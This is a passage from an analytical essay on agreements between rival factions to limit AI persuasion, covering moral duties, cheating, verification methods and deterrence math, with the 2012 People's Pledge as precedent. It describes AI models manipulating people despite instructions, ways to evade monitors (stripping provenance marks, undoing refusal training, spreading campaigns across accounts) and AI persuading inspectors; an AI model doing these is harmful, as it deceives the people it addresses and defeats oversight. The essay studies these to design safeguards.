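An agreement that only repeats an existing duty can still be worth signing. Ord points out that society routinely gives people non-moral reasons to do moral things, such as the threat of jail for murder, and laws against murder are useful even though murder was already wrong. The 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture banned something governments already had a duty not to do, but it also defined torture and required states to prosecute or extradite suspects. A restraint agreement could similarly turn a vague duty not to manipulate into a list of banned methods, with inspections and penalties.

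This also makes counterfactual trust less important. If neither faction gives anything up in exchange for the other's promise, neither has to know what the other would have done without it. The Conservers lose nothing if the Settlers were never going to manipulate anyone.

The agreement might strengthen the duty. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. Settler campaign staff who follow the rules for ten years to avoid penalties might come to think of manipulation as beneath them. But others might see honesty as a concession to the Conservers and drop it when the agreement ends.

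A deal is harder to make if only one side accepts a duty not to manipulate. That side would not manipulate the other anyway, so it would have to offer something else in return, such as limits on its honest campaigning or a share of the planets.

### Some restraint owed outright, and more by agreement

The factions could accept that respect forbids some methods whatever the other side does, and requires further restraint only under fair terms that bind both sides. The forbidden methods would include lies, invented threats and secret omissions by an adviser that seems neutral. The further restraint would cover uninvited contact and large volumes of honest argument. The Settlers would owe the Conservers the first kind of restraint unconditionally, but could ask for something in return for the second.

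One difficulty is deciding which methods respect forbids and which the factions can negotiate over. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, a 2017 article, ranks paternalistic acts partly by how far they supplant a person's own agency. Lying to a Conserver about an asteroid takes nearly the whole decision away from her, while telling her something true that she didn't ask for leaves her free to judge it. But the ranking has no obvious cut-off point, and rapid honest argument falls somewhere in the middle. Each faction would also be inclined to treat its rival's methods as forbidden and its own as negotiable. The factions would therefore need an agreement partly to decide what they already owe each other.

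It is also unclear why restraint of the second kind should depend on what the other side does. If it is slightly wrong to bother an ordinary Settler with uninvited arguments, it seems slightly wrong whatever her leaders do.

Marshall doesn't discuss agreements like this one, but his idea of a presumption that other reasons can defeat suggests an answer. While the Settlers are campaigning, the Conservers have a strong reason to campaign too, because they could otherwise lose much of their influence. That reason can outweigh the presumption against bothering ordinary Settlers. If the Settlers stop, the Conservers lose that reason and the presumption applies again.

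On this account, the factions have a duty not to use AI persuasion on each other even without an agreement. But neither can safely stop first unless it trusts the other to follow. A mutual promise is worth having because it removes each side's excuse for ignoring the duty.

The terms must also be fair, because a very small faction could reasonably object that it has no duty to accept rules that stop it from growing.

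### If one side cheats

Suppose the Conservers discover that the Settlers' leaders have secretly been running a manipulative campaign. On a strict Kantian view, this frees the Conservers from the agreement but not from the duties they had before it. Kant notoriously thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, so he certainly wouldn't have let the Conservers lie to Settlers just because Settlers had lied to them.

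H. L. A. Hart and later John Rawls developed a principle of fair play that makes duties more conditional. It holds that people who benefit from a scheme in which others limit their own freedom should accept the same limits when their turn comes. The duty lasts only while enough others do their share, so the Settlers' cheating would release the Conservers from it.

The principle of fair play might also bind a third faction that never signed but whose members enjoy being left alone. Robert Nozick objected to this use of the principle. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns providing entertainment. He argued that even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, you don't owe them a day of your time when your turn comes, because you never agreed to it.

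T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out. A Conserver could reasonably reject a principle that required her faction to give up honest campaigning while the Settlers kept campaigning, since she would lose much of her say in the decision. But a Settler who knew nothing of her leaders' campaign could reasonably reject a principle that let the Conservers manipulate her in return. So the Conservers could resume honest campaigning, but could not start manipulating the Settlers.

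The Conservers may not accept Scanlon's test, though, because it counts only the reasons people have on their own behalf, and the value an untouched planet has in itself isn't one of them. A Conserver could object to losing her say, but the ruin of the planets, which she cares about most, wouldn't directly count.

International law makes a similar distinction. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one side generally lets the other suspend a two-party treaty. The convention makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, including bans on reprisals against them, so a state may not mistreat prisoners even if its enemy does.

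### Members and their leaders

The exception makes sense because the victims of a reprisal are usually not the people who broke the rules. Marshall allows that a persuader may owe no respect to someone who has treated him with contempt. If the Settlers' leaders ran a covert campaign, they showed contempt for the Conservers, but a Settler who joined because she likes the idea of living on other planets did not.

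The Conservers therefore owe the faction what they promised it, such as limits on campaigning or a share of planets, and its leaders can forfeit this by cheating. They also owe each member honesty and freedom from manipulation. Her leaders can't forfeit these protections for her, but she can waive them herself. Marshall thinks that two people with comparable training in persuasion could consent to an unrestricted attempt to change each other's minds without disrespecting each other. Volunteers from both factions could do the same with equally strong AI systems.

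Some members are harder to classify. A programmer who built the covert campaign has less reason to complain than a member who had never heard of it, and members who learn of the cheating and keep the same leaders take on some of the responsibility. But a faction sending mass messages can't easily reach these people without also reaching everyone else.

Even honest campaigning in response would disturb Settlers who had registered to be left alone and had done nothing wrong. The Conservers could start more narrowly, by telling Settlers that their leaders broke the agreement. Settlers have a strong interest in knowing that, and telling them might do more to stop the cheating than another argument about planets.

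### The case for arguing anyway

Restraint can be insulting, though so far it has seemed the respectful choice. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture on vaccine misinformation, meeting Rebecca, a pregnant waitress, in a diner. She believes the government has falsified the science and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David's lecture contains exactly the right evidence, but he decides that she can't reason about the subject and says nothing.

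Galley argues that David treats Rebecca paternalistically. He does not trust her to engage with his reasons, so he avoids trying to persuade her. He puts his own judgement of her competence above hers and sees her as something to manage. Galley thinks he should instead assume that she has made a mistake, such as relying on bad sources, and that good evidence could correct it. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whom Marshall quotes as opponents, similarly think that mutual respect requires constructive interaction with people who disagree.

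This is a serious challenge to a restraint agreement. One argument for protecting a Conserver from 37 true claims is that she can't properly weigh them, and David thinks the same of Rebecca. If a Settler has facts that bear on her decision, sharing them and trusting her to cope may be more respectful.

But Galley objects only to holding back out of distrust. If the Settlers limit their AI because the Conservers are doing the same, and both want to save resources, they aren't judging anyone's intelligence. A limit on AI also leaves Settlers free to talk to Conservers themselves. The charge of condescension is stronger against leaders who sign because they think their own members would fall for the other side's arguments.

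Restraint can also mean leaving people to make what one sees as a terrible mistake. Suppose a Settler believes that if humanity stays on Earth, a single catastrophe could kill everyone, including the Conserver's grandchildren. Politeness would be a poor reason not to warn her. He might even think the stakes justify leaving out facts that weaken his case.

Breakey answers that good consequences don't normally justify violating someone's autonomy, but he allows that they might in especially rare, urgent and high-stakes circumstances. Allocating the stars would qualify, and both factions could claim the exception in support of opposite conclusions. A Settler who thinks it applies to him therefore has to consider that the Conservers could use it too. That gives him a prudential reason to agree in advance that neither side will use it, though it may not convince someone who is sure he is right.

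### People who think persuasion is a duty

Religious missionaries have long faced the question of whether respect requires restraint. In *The Ethics of Evangelism* (2011), the philosopher Elmer Thiessen argues that trying to convert people is not wrong in itself, and he proposes criteria for doing it ethically. Missionaries should avoid coercion, psychological manipulation and untruthfulness, and should follow the Golden Rule by being willing to have others try to convert them in the same way. Penn Jillette, a magician and atheist, defended missionaries more bluntly by asking how much you would have to hate someone to believe in everlasting life and not tell them about it.

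Thiessen's approach fits the ban on manipulation well, since a believer who gives up lying loses nothing she was entitled to. The Golden Rule is less reliable, because a Settler who is certain nothing could change his mind may be happy to let the Conservers use any method on him. The rule works better if he imagines the method used on his teenage son.

The limits on honest campaigning are harder for such a believer to accept. Ord notes that people can't make trades that require them to do what they consider strictly forbidden, and the believer may consider silence forbidden. She might still sign if her duty is to bear witness rather than to convert as many people as possible, since the agreement would let her speak to anyone she met and let her faction's AI answer anyone who asked.

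If she cares about the number of converts, restraint also protects her own side. Two equally good campaigns might win equal numbers from each other, leaving as many people in error as before. She may reply that the truth has an advantage, so her side would win more converts, but this is the same overconfidence that makes an even split hard to agree on. Or she may reply that she has a duty to her particular neighbour, whatever the totals. A faction of people who think this duty extends to AI persuasion couldn't honestly sign the second part of the agreement, though it could still sign the first.

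### Members' claim to hear the other side

Leaders can make promises about the AI systems their faction runs, the money it spends and the people who speak for it. It is less clear whether the Conservers' leaders can agree on their members' behalf that the Settlers will stay silent. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas". McKenna quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."

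A Conserver's claim to hear the Settlers doesn't oblige any Settler to talk to her. She would have no complaint if the Settlers lost interest, but she can complain that her own leaders gave something up to get them to stop talking to her. Employees have had a similar complaint. In 2010, the US Justice Department took action against Google, Apple and four other companies over agreements not to cold-call each other's staff. Employees missed out on job offers because of promises their employers had made to one another.

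Leaders who want the agreement to keep members loyal may be manipulating them, because Breakey's definition covers attempts to maintain a belief that someone holds. Suppose the Conservers' leaders know that the planetary surveys found no life, fear that members would give this too much weight, and negotiate a ban that stops the Settlers from telling them. If the members have no reason to expect this, the leaders are doing to their own members what Anna did to Bob.

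Members may even have a duty to listen. Galley draws on Regina Rini's argument that people should be open to attempts to persuade them. Marshall describes a related duty in Rini's work as imperfect, which in Kant's ethics means people have some choice about when and how to fulfil it. A Conserver could therefore turn away the Settlers' AI tonight, or ask never to receive uninvited messages, as long as she is willing to hear a Settler's case sometime. Complete separation between the factions would make it much harder for her to hear one.

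This is another reason to ban uninvited contact rather than all contact. The leaders should also publish the full terms, so that members know which messages they aren't receiving. The Settlers should keep a public statement of their best case, including their replies to objections, where any Conserver can read it without her leaders knowing.

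## Whether a breach could be detected and punished

Suppose the Conservers and Settlers sign an agreement that bans manipulation and uninvited contact with registered members. A year later, several thousand Conservers join the Settlers. Their old leaders want to know whether these people changed their own minds or a Settler AI had been talking to them. An inspector both factions trust could look at the messages members receive, the factions' AI systems, the records of the computers that run those systems, and the members' opinions.

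### Messages

Uninvited contact is the easiest breach to find, because the inspector only has to know who sent a message and whether the recipient asked for it. Suppose the Settlers' AI secretly writes to 1 percent of Conservers, chosen at random. If 300 Conservers have agreed to report every uninvited message, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them will be contacted. Their software should send the report automatically, since a volunteer who finds the message convincing may not report it.

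A careful cheat wouldn't choose people at random, though. The Settlers could avoid Conservers who seem likely to report them, and their AI could pose as a new friend on an astronomy forum. The inspector would then have to work out whether the friend was a person. Provenance marks could help. These are signals that developers add to AI output so that others can recognise it later, such as a statistical pattern in the choice of words. But a Settler could avoid leaving a mark by rewriting the text or using a model whose developer never added one. Even an intact mark identifies only the model, not its user. Text with a popular assistant's mark could come from the Settlers' leaders, a sympathiser acting alone, or a Conserver who wanted help with her spelling.

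Judging whether a message manipulates someone is much harder. In the 2021 discussion of these agreements, Christiano imagined a future in which automated systems would read most of his messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. Wei Dai asked how such a system could recognise an AI that spent months converting Christiano to some ideology if each message looked like part of a normal conversation about ethics.

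Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. The clearest case is an attacker whose AI drafts a hundred replies and sends the one it predicts will persuade the target most. A defending AI that predicts equally well will expect the message to have the same effect, and can warn the target or explain the message's error.

Using AI to check a rival's messages for manipulation reassures only factions with roughly equal AI. If the Settlers' AI predicts people's reactions much better than the Conservers' AI does, the Conservers' AI may classify a manipulative message as an ordinary argument. The weaker faction therefore can't check the stronger one by reading its messages. It would do better with rules on contact, speed and length, which a simple program can check.

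Even an equally good defender sees only the message that arrives, not the 99 drafts the attacker discarded. It can tell that the message favors settlement, but an honest argument for settlement would too. Christiano thought that after a few such messages the defender would notice that the errors all favored the same side. Dai was more worried about false philosophical claims whose errors neither the person nor the AI could find. This could happen with a question like whether an untouched planet has value in itself.

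Dai also saw a danger in filters that work. Suppose the Conservers' filter flags anything a member would not normally say. A Conserver who sincerely changes her mind would then look like the victim of an attack, and her friends' AI systems might block her. She might learn to keep quiet, and people's moral views would develop only in directions the filters allowed.

### AI systems

The inspector could instead test the Settlers' AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and false promises. For another,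 they told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers had asked the AI to manipulate people, and in 8.8 percent when they hadn't. About 50 independent replies of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference this large, so an inspector could probably tell if the Settlers had ordered their AI to manipulate people. The 8.8 percent rate is a problem for a total ban, because an AI with a persuasive goal apparently sometimes manipulates people even when it is instructed not to deceive them. The factions would have to tolerate some rate of manipulation, and a faction could cheat by staying just below it.

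Counting manipulative tactics doesn't measure how well they work. On public policy, the model told to manipulate was not detectably more persuasive than the other model, although it did better on one measure each in finance and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's opinions and behaviour, while attacks on outsiders were associated with more. The AI had the most effect on investments and the least on health, and results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test in which British volunteers discuss taxes would therefore reveal little about how the Settlers' AI affects committed Conservers. The inspector would need Conserver volunteers, who would risk being converted.

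The inspector must also check that the Settlers use the same system that passed the test. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that an AI provider publish a cryptographic hash of its model, a short code that would change if the model changed. The provider would also commit to a record of the calculations behind each reply, and auditors would check some replies at random. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar scheme in which the customer repeats part of the calculation inside a secure processor and compares the result with the provider's record. A mismatch would expose a substitute model or an invented answer.

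Checking every calculation in full would be too slow. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a full cryptographic proof can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters. The paper proposes that the provider reveal only small random samples of each calculation. One check may miss a cheat, but many checks probably won't, and the method suits providers who would be penalized if caught.

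Even when the right model is running, its provider can steer its output. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that outside observation alone generally can't show whether this is happening. It proposes secure hardware that reports which settings are active, a tamper-evident log of every change, and independent auditors who compare the settings with the provider's declared policy. Evaluators working inside the developer could also read the Settlers' instructions to the model, which determine whether it argues for settlement.

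These methods only apply to systems the inspector knows about, so they would miss a second system that the Settlers kept elsewhere or an open model that a sympathiser downloaded. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the same difficulty between states. It considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The rivals would have to believe both that the known AI systems are safe and that there are no others. The paper also notes that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can easily undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A system that refused to manipulate people during an inspection might therefore agree to do it later.

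### Computing logs

Large AI systems need many specialised chips, which are easier to find than persuasive messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check on one another's AI computing. The technical ones are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The researchers think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technical ones.

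*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a hash of all the traffic entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and a separate secure facility would check it without showing it to the auditor. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of revealing this.

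This would show whether the operator was hiding some of its work, but the device isn't meant to judge whether its declared work is allowed. A persuasion campaign consists of conversations, as does most ordinary use of a chatbot, so the facility would have to examine what the Settlers' AI said. That brings back the problem of recognising manipulation.

The campaign might also be too small to notice. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Suppose the Settlers' AI writes 3,000 words to each of a million Conservers, and one chip can produce 1,000 words a second across all the conversations it handles. One chip could run the campaign in about 35 days. The speed is a rough assumption, but even at a hundredth of that speed the Settlers would be far below the threshold. A sympathiser running a small model on a laptop would not appear in any data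 centre's records.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two more methods that suit training better than persuasion. In compute accounting, a data centre registers what its chips do and shows that too little chip time remains for a violation. A month's use of one chip would be too small to detect this way. The second method restricts the flow of data in and out of groups of chips so that they can't efficiently join a large training run. The chips can still produce text, which is all a persuader needs.

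Whistleblowers and interviews may work better because they don't depend on the size of the computers. Baker and colleagues say the success of these methods depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A campaign with hundreds of human canvassers would be hard to keep secret, but five people might be enough to run one with AI, and a sympathiser acting alone has no accomplices who could report it.

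### Effects on people

The inspector could ignore the technology and ask people what they think. Suppose 50 percent of Conservers favor allowing some settlement, and the inspector wants to know whether a secret campaign has raised this to 52 percent. A shift of two points is about what one conversation with an AI achieved in the American election experiment. If the inspector surveys one group before the suspected campaign and another after it, the number of people needed in each group is

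(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the inspector an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of this size. Even with nearly 20,000 interviews, the inspector would therefore miss one such shift in five. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000 people in each group.

The survey would not show what caused the shift. Conservers might have changed their minds because of a new discovery, a popular book or honest conversations with Settler friends. The inspector could learn more by giving software that blocks messages from strangers to a random half of some volunteers. If only the half without the software drifted towards the Settlers, messages from strangers would be the likely cause. But the inspector still wouldn't know whether the Settlers' leaders or a sympathiser had sent them.

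A survey also detects a breach only after the persuasion has changed people's views, and it might miss a campaign aimed at a few hundred local organisers until they had begun to persuade everyone else.

### What inspection gives away

Closer inspection would catch more cheats but would also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a formal model of two states to argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. In the model, an agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states can't agree. If inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, they could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

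Their first case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed them because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war.

Inspection has to be most intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce, usable at many sites and similar to something civilian. Coe and Vaynman write about weapons, but a persuasive AI has all four traits. If the Settlers showed their AI to a Conserver inspector, the Conservers could copy its training method. If the Conservers let a Settler inspector read their members' messages, the Settlers would learn which members had doubts and what the doubts were, which would help the Settlers recruit them.

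The factions could limit themselves to rules that each can check on its own side. Between the world wars, the great powers had the most success with limits on large warships, which spies could count without formal inspections. A ban on uninvited contact also wouldn't need inspections, because the Conservers can look for Settler messages among their own members. They should rely on volunteers to share their messages, since leaders who could read every member's messages might use them to find dissenters.

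Some newer methods reduce the trade-off by keeping the data secret. *IMMACULATE* uses hashes to keep the model confidential, and Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to show the auditor only hashes. Timing may help too. Vaynman argues in a later book that political uncertainty, such as a change of leaders, can make arms control possible. Rivals that already have an informal understanding may then sign a lightly monitored agreement, while those that expect deception may take a calculated risk on one with intensive checks.

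### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

The factions can deter cheating without catching most of it, provided they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose they face the same choice each round. As in the one-shot contest between equal factions, each gets 50 a round under restraint and 25 in an open contest, while a faction that campaigns alone gets 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. This could reflect impatience or a one in ten chance that there will be no next round. If inspectors catch a breach, both factions campaign openly from then on.

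Permanent restraint is worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 to each faction, and a permanent open contest is worth 250. Suppose the Settlers cheat for one round. They get 100 now, and all later rounds together are worth 0.9 × 250 = 225 to them if inspectors catch them or 0.9 × 500 = 450 if not. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth 550 − 225p, which is no better than restraint if p is at least 50/225, or about 22 percent. The threshold is the same if they plan to cheat in every round until someone catches them.

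The payoff of 100 exaggerates what a campaign can win, but this doesn't affect the threshold. If only a tenth of all influence is open to persuasion, the payoffs for cheating, restraint and open contest become 55, 50 and 47.5. The gain from cheating and the loss from being caught shrink by the same proportion, so 22 percent is still enough, though other changes affect the threshold much more.

| Assumption | Chance of catching each breach that deters cheating |
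|---|---|
| Equal factions, discount factor 0.9 | 22 percent |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 50 percent |
| False alarm ends the agreement in 5 percent of rounds | 37 percent |
| Cheating faction has a 2 to 1 advantage | 100 percent |
| An undetected breach wins everything permanently | 67 percent |

If the discount factor is below two thirds, future losses matter too little for even certain detection to deter a breach. If the factions discount the future only because any round might be the last, this happens when the chance that a given round is the last exceeds one in three. Restraint would therefore break down as the allocation of the stars approached, however good the inspectors were.

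Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent party, which is unrealistic for persuasion. A sympathiser's campaign could look official, and a Conserver hardliner could fake a Settler campaign to wreck the agreement. The more likely false alarms are to end the agreement anyway, the less a faction loses if its own cheating ends it. The factions could instead respond to a suspected breach with a few rounds of open campaigning and then return to restraint, but this milder penalty would deter real cheating less.

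If the Conservers have a 2 to 1 advantage, they lose little when the agreement collapses, because an open contest still gives them 44.4 a round. Only certain detection would deter them, whereas a 14 percent chance of detection would deter the Settlers. If Christiano is right about sophistication, the stronger faction's messages are also the hardest for its rival to judge. A payment to the stronger side, or a larger share of the stars, would therefore help discourage it from cheating as well as persuade it to sign.

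Catching a breach also means finding out who was responsible. If the 300 volunteers noticed 95 percent of campaigns, but inspectors could trace only one in five of those to the Settlers' leaders, the overall chance of catching a breach would be 19 percent, just below the threshold even for equal factions.

### When the damage is permanent

The basic calculation assumes that after a breach the victim is as strong as before and can campaign in return, which may not hold if converts stay converted. In the extreme case, an undetected campaign permanently wins the whole prize, worth 1,000, while one that inspectors stop in time leads to open contest, worth 250. If p is the chance that inspectors stop it in time, cheating is worth 1,000 − 750p. To deter cheating, inspectors must then stop two thirds of such campaigns before they take effect, since finding out afterwards achieves nothing.

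Most of the AI's effect faded within months in the British experiments. But those participants went back to their normal lives, whereas a Conserver who joined the Settlers might make new friends and hear mostly Settler arguments from then on. Her conversion would also only have to last until the allocation.

Converted victims also stop objecting. A Conserver who has become a Settler may be grateful to the AI that changed her mind, so she is unlikely to report it and may oppose any penalty. Each conversion therefore leaves the Conservers with one fewer potential witness and the Settlers with one more supporter. If the campaign converts the Conservers' leaders, the people with the power to demand a penalty may no longer want one. Arms control doesn't have this problem, since a state that falls behind in an arms race still wants to catch up.

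The factions could base penalties on forbidden contact instead of on complaints. The Settlers would then face a penalty for sending the messages, even if no recipient was unhappy. When she registers, a member could also authorise a trustee to complain on her behalf if she changes sides soon after such contact. But this lets her earlier decision override her later judgement, and she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

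A stronger remedy would fix each faction's share of influence on the day it signs, so that gaining converts would not increase the Settlers' share of the stars. This would remove the reward for manipulation, but a sincere convert would still be counted for the cause she had rejected. The factions could instead ignore only conversions that followed a proven breach, though a Conserver hardliner would then have a reason to fake a breach.

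### Penalties held in escrow

A deposit that a faction forfeits for cheating can deter breaches even if the victim can't retaliate. Ord points out that a large enough deposit can keep both parties honest even when they are unlikely to discover deception. In the basic calculation, if inspectors catch only 10 percent of breaches, each faction would have to deposit about 275, which it would lose as soon as inspectors proved a breach. If they catch only 5 percent, the deposit would be 775, more than the 500 that restraint is worth in total.

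Patell and Guest find three difficulties with escrow between states, one of which is deciding when to return the deposit. A state could wait until it got its money back and then attack. They suggest a deposit that the owner can keep using, such as AI chips housed abroad and operated remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. The Settlers could similarly keep their main AI systems in a data centre run by a neutral party.

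The size of the deposit is also hard to set, because powerful AI might make its owner so rich that a sum considered enormous today would be trivial later. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made up of things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. The factions could do better by staking part of their claim to the stars. A faction that cheated would then lose some of what it cheated to win, and the deposit would gain value as the prize did. This works only if whoever allocates the stars will enforce the forfeit.

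Finally, a powerful state might take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest, as a partial answer, that the holder destroy the deposit as soon as the breach begins. The Settlers might not need force, because their AI could persuade the trustee that they had done nothing wrong. The agreement would have to protect trustees, inspectors and judges from both factions' AI at least as strictly as it protects members.

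Patell and Guest think losses that a state can avoid by keeping its commitment are more promising than losses it has already taken. If the Settlers destroyed half of their persuasion systems to show good faith, it would prove little, because a faction planning to cheat would gain even more than an honest one from winning its rival's trust and so would be willing to do the same. New leaders might also abandon the commitment, or the old ones might change once they had the power to break it. A deposit still works under new leaders, as long as they want it back.

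### AI providers as enforcers

If the Conservers and Settlers both rent their AI from the same company, the company could enforce the agreement. It is in a better position than any other inspector to recognise manipulation, because its own AI writes the messages. It could keep the attacker's discarded drafts, which the defender can't see in Christiano's example, along with the instructions that asked for them. It could also refuse requests or suspend the account during a campaign, before many people had changed sides.

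The company would need to know which accounts belong to the factions. If the Settlers registered theirs, the company could hold those accounts to the agreed rules. A covert campaign from an ordinary account would be harder to detect, because it could look like a student's essay on space settlement or a novelist's dialogue. The company could look for accounts that hold thousands of similar conversations with different people, but a patient faction might spread its campaign across many accounts.

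A cheat could also go to a provider that hadn't agreed to enforce anything, or run an open model. The British experiments showed that even a small open model can be persuasive, but enforcement by the leading companies might still leave cheats with weaker AI than those companies sell. Enforcement would work best if every company with a highly persuasive model took part.

The factions would also have to trust the company, which might favor one of them or ignore a valuable customer's breaches. Its decisions would be hard to check from outside, for the reasons in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, so it would need the same logs and independent auditors as the factions. Competing companies could check some of each other's work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes a method for identifying the correct output when two competing servers' results differ,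 in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the length of the calculation. This would show which company had run the model correctly, but not whether either had been right to suspend a faction's account.

A company that could cut off either faction's AI would have great power over both. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Here, a panel chosen by both factions and by neutral groups could decide on suspensions. Neither faction should have a veto, since the accused faction would use it to block its own suspension. The panel would need to decide quickly, because a campaign in the last week before the allocation could succeed while the panel was still hearing evidence.

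## Earlier agreements between rivals to stop persuading

In January 2012, Scott Brown, the Republican US senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, signed the People's Pledge, an agreement to discourage outside groups from advertising in their race. This did part of what the Conservers and Settlers want. Both campaigns could still advertise as much as they could afford, so the pledge restrained the candidates' sympathisers more than the candidates.

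### The People's Pledge

The outside groups included companies, the parties' own committees and super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. None of them signed anything, and the candidates couldn't order them to stop, so Brown and Warren agreed to penalise their own campaigns. Blue Mass Group (2012), a political blog, published the full text of the agreement. If a group ran a television, radio or online ad that supported one candidate or attacked the other, the candidate it helped had to give half the ad's cost to a charity the rival chose. The campaign had three days to pay once it discovered the ad's cost, duration and source. According to Fandos's *Warren, Brown Sign Pledge to Regulate Third-Party Advertisements*, the campaigns themselves watched for ads and enforced the penalties.

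The candidates also sent two joint letters. In one, they told outside groups that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help." In the other, they asked television and radio stations to refuse such ads, which the stations had no obligation to run.

Under the pledge, the candidate who benefited from an ad paid no matter who had placed it. The factions could copy this by making the Settlers pay for any forbidden message that favors settlement. Inspectors would then not need to work out whether the Settlers' leaders or a sympathiser had run an AI persuasion campaign.

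The drawback is that one side's supporters can fake a violation by the other. A reader of Blue Mass Group asked what would stop a covert pro-Brown group from running attacks on Brown that seemed to come from Warren's side, so that she would have to pay. This is expensive with television ads, because Brown's supporters would have to spend $1 million attacking their own candidate to cost Warren $500,000. A Conserver hardliner could fake a Settler AI campaign for almost nothing.

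The penalty was also weaker than the letter to the groups implied. If a group spent $1 million on ads for Warren, she would lose $500,000 but gain $1 million in advertising. She would be worse off only if a dollar of her own campaign money were worth more than twice as much to her as a dollar the group spent. So the fine alone probably doesn't explain why the groups stayed away. They may have worried more about embarrassing a candidate who had publicly asked them to stay out.

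### Whether the pledge held

*Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds* (Bierman, 2012) reports that the pledge was still working in August, though many people had expected it to collapse. Outside groups had spent more than $90 million on Senate races in 16 states that year, but none of it had gone to the Massachusetts race since January. Party officials estimated that, before the pledge, groups had spent about $3 million on ads against Brown and more than $1.6 million on ads against Warren.

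Two groups tested the agreement early by advertising for Brown. In March he agreed to pay $1,000 and $34,545 to the Autism Consortium, which implies that the ads had cost about $2,000 and $69,000. CBS News' *Brown Campaign To Pay Up For Violation Of Outside Ad Pledge* reported that Brown's own campaign contacted one of the groups, CAPE PAC, about its Google ads and then acknowledged the breach. Bierman thought these quick payments helped remove doubts that the candidates would comply.

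The agreement lasted until the November election, which Warren won. In a law review essay, Sitaraman (2016) describes it as a self-enforcing contract that kept third-party television, radio and internet advertising out of the most expensive Senate race in history.

That is better than the simple theory of repeated games predicts, since cooperation should fail as the last round approaches, and an election has a fixed last round. One difference is that the voters who would decide the race could see whether Brown and Warren paid, so a candidate who broke the promise could lose support before election day. The Conservers and Settlers would be in a similar position only if people outside both factions had some say in allocating the stars and could find out about breaches in time.

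*A Plea for A Pledge*, a study summary from Common Cause, which campaigned for such pledges, compares Massachusetts with competitive Senate races in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio. Outside groups accounted for 9 percent of spending in Massachusetts and an average of 57 percent in the other three states. In Massachusetts, 36 percent of television ads were negative, compared with 84 percent in the other states. The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the pledge, because candidates willing to sign one may also be less inclined to run negative ads. The near-disappearance of outside ads after January is stronger evidence of the pledge's effect because it happened within one race.

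### Where the money went instead

The pledge didn't cover mail, telephone calls or home visits, and outside groups used all of them. The Washington Times (2012) reported in October that super PACs and other groups had spent more than $2.3 million on these methods in the previous two months. That was a small amount compared with other races, but Dooling, in an article for PR Watch, noted that the groups had moved to less noticeable methods. The Washington Times also described a union that switched its internet ads from supporting Warren to supporting President Obama, which the pledge allowed.

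Donors could no longer help by funding outside ads, so they gave to the candidates, whose funds reached near-record levels. Bierman reports that the campaigns' consultants also gained, because they earn much of their income from placing ads and now had more control over the message. Voters may therefore have seen plenty of advertising, but more of it came from the candidates, who had to put their names to it.

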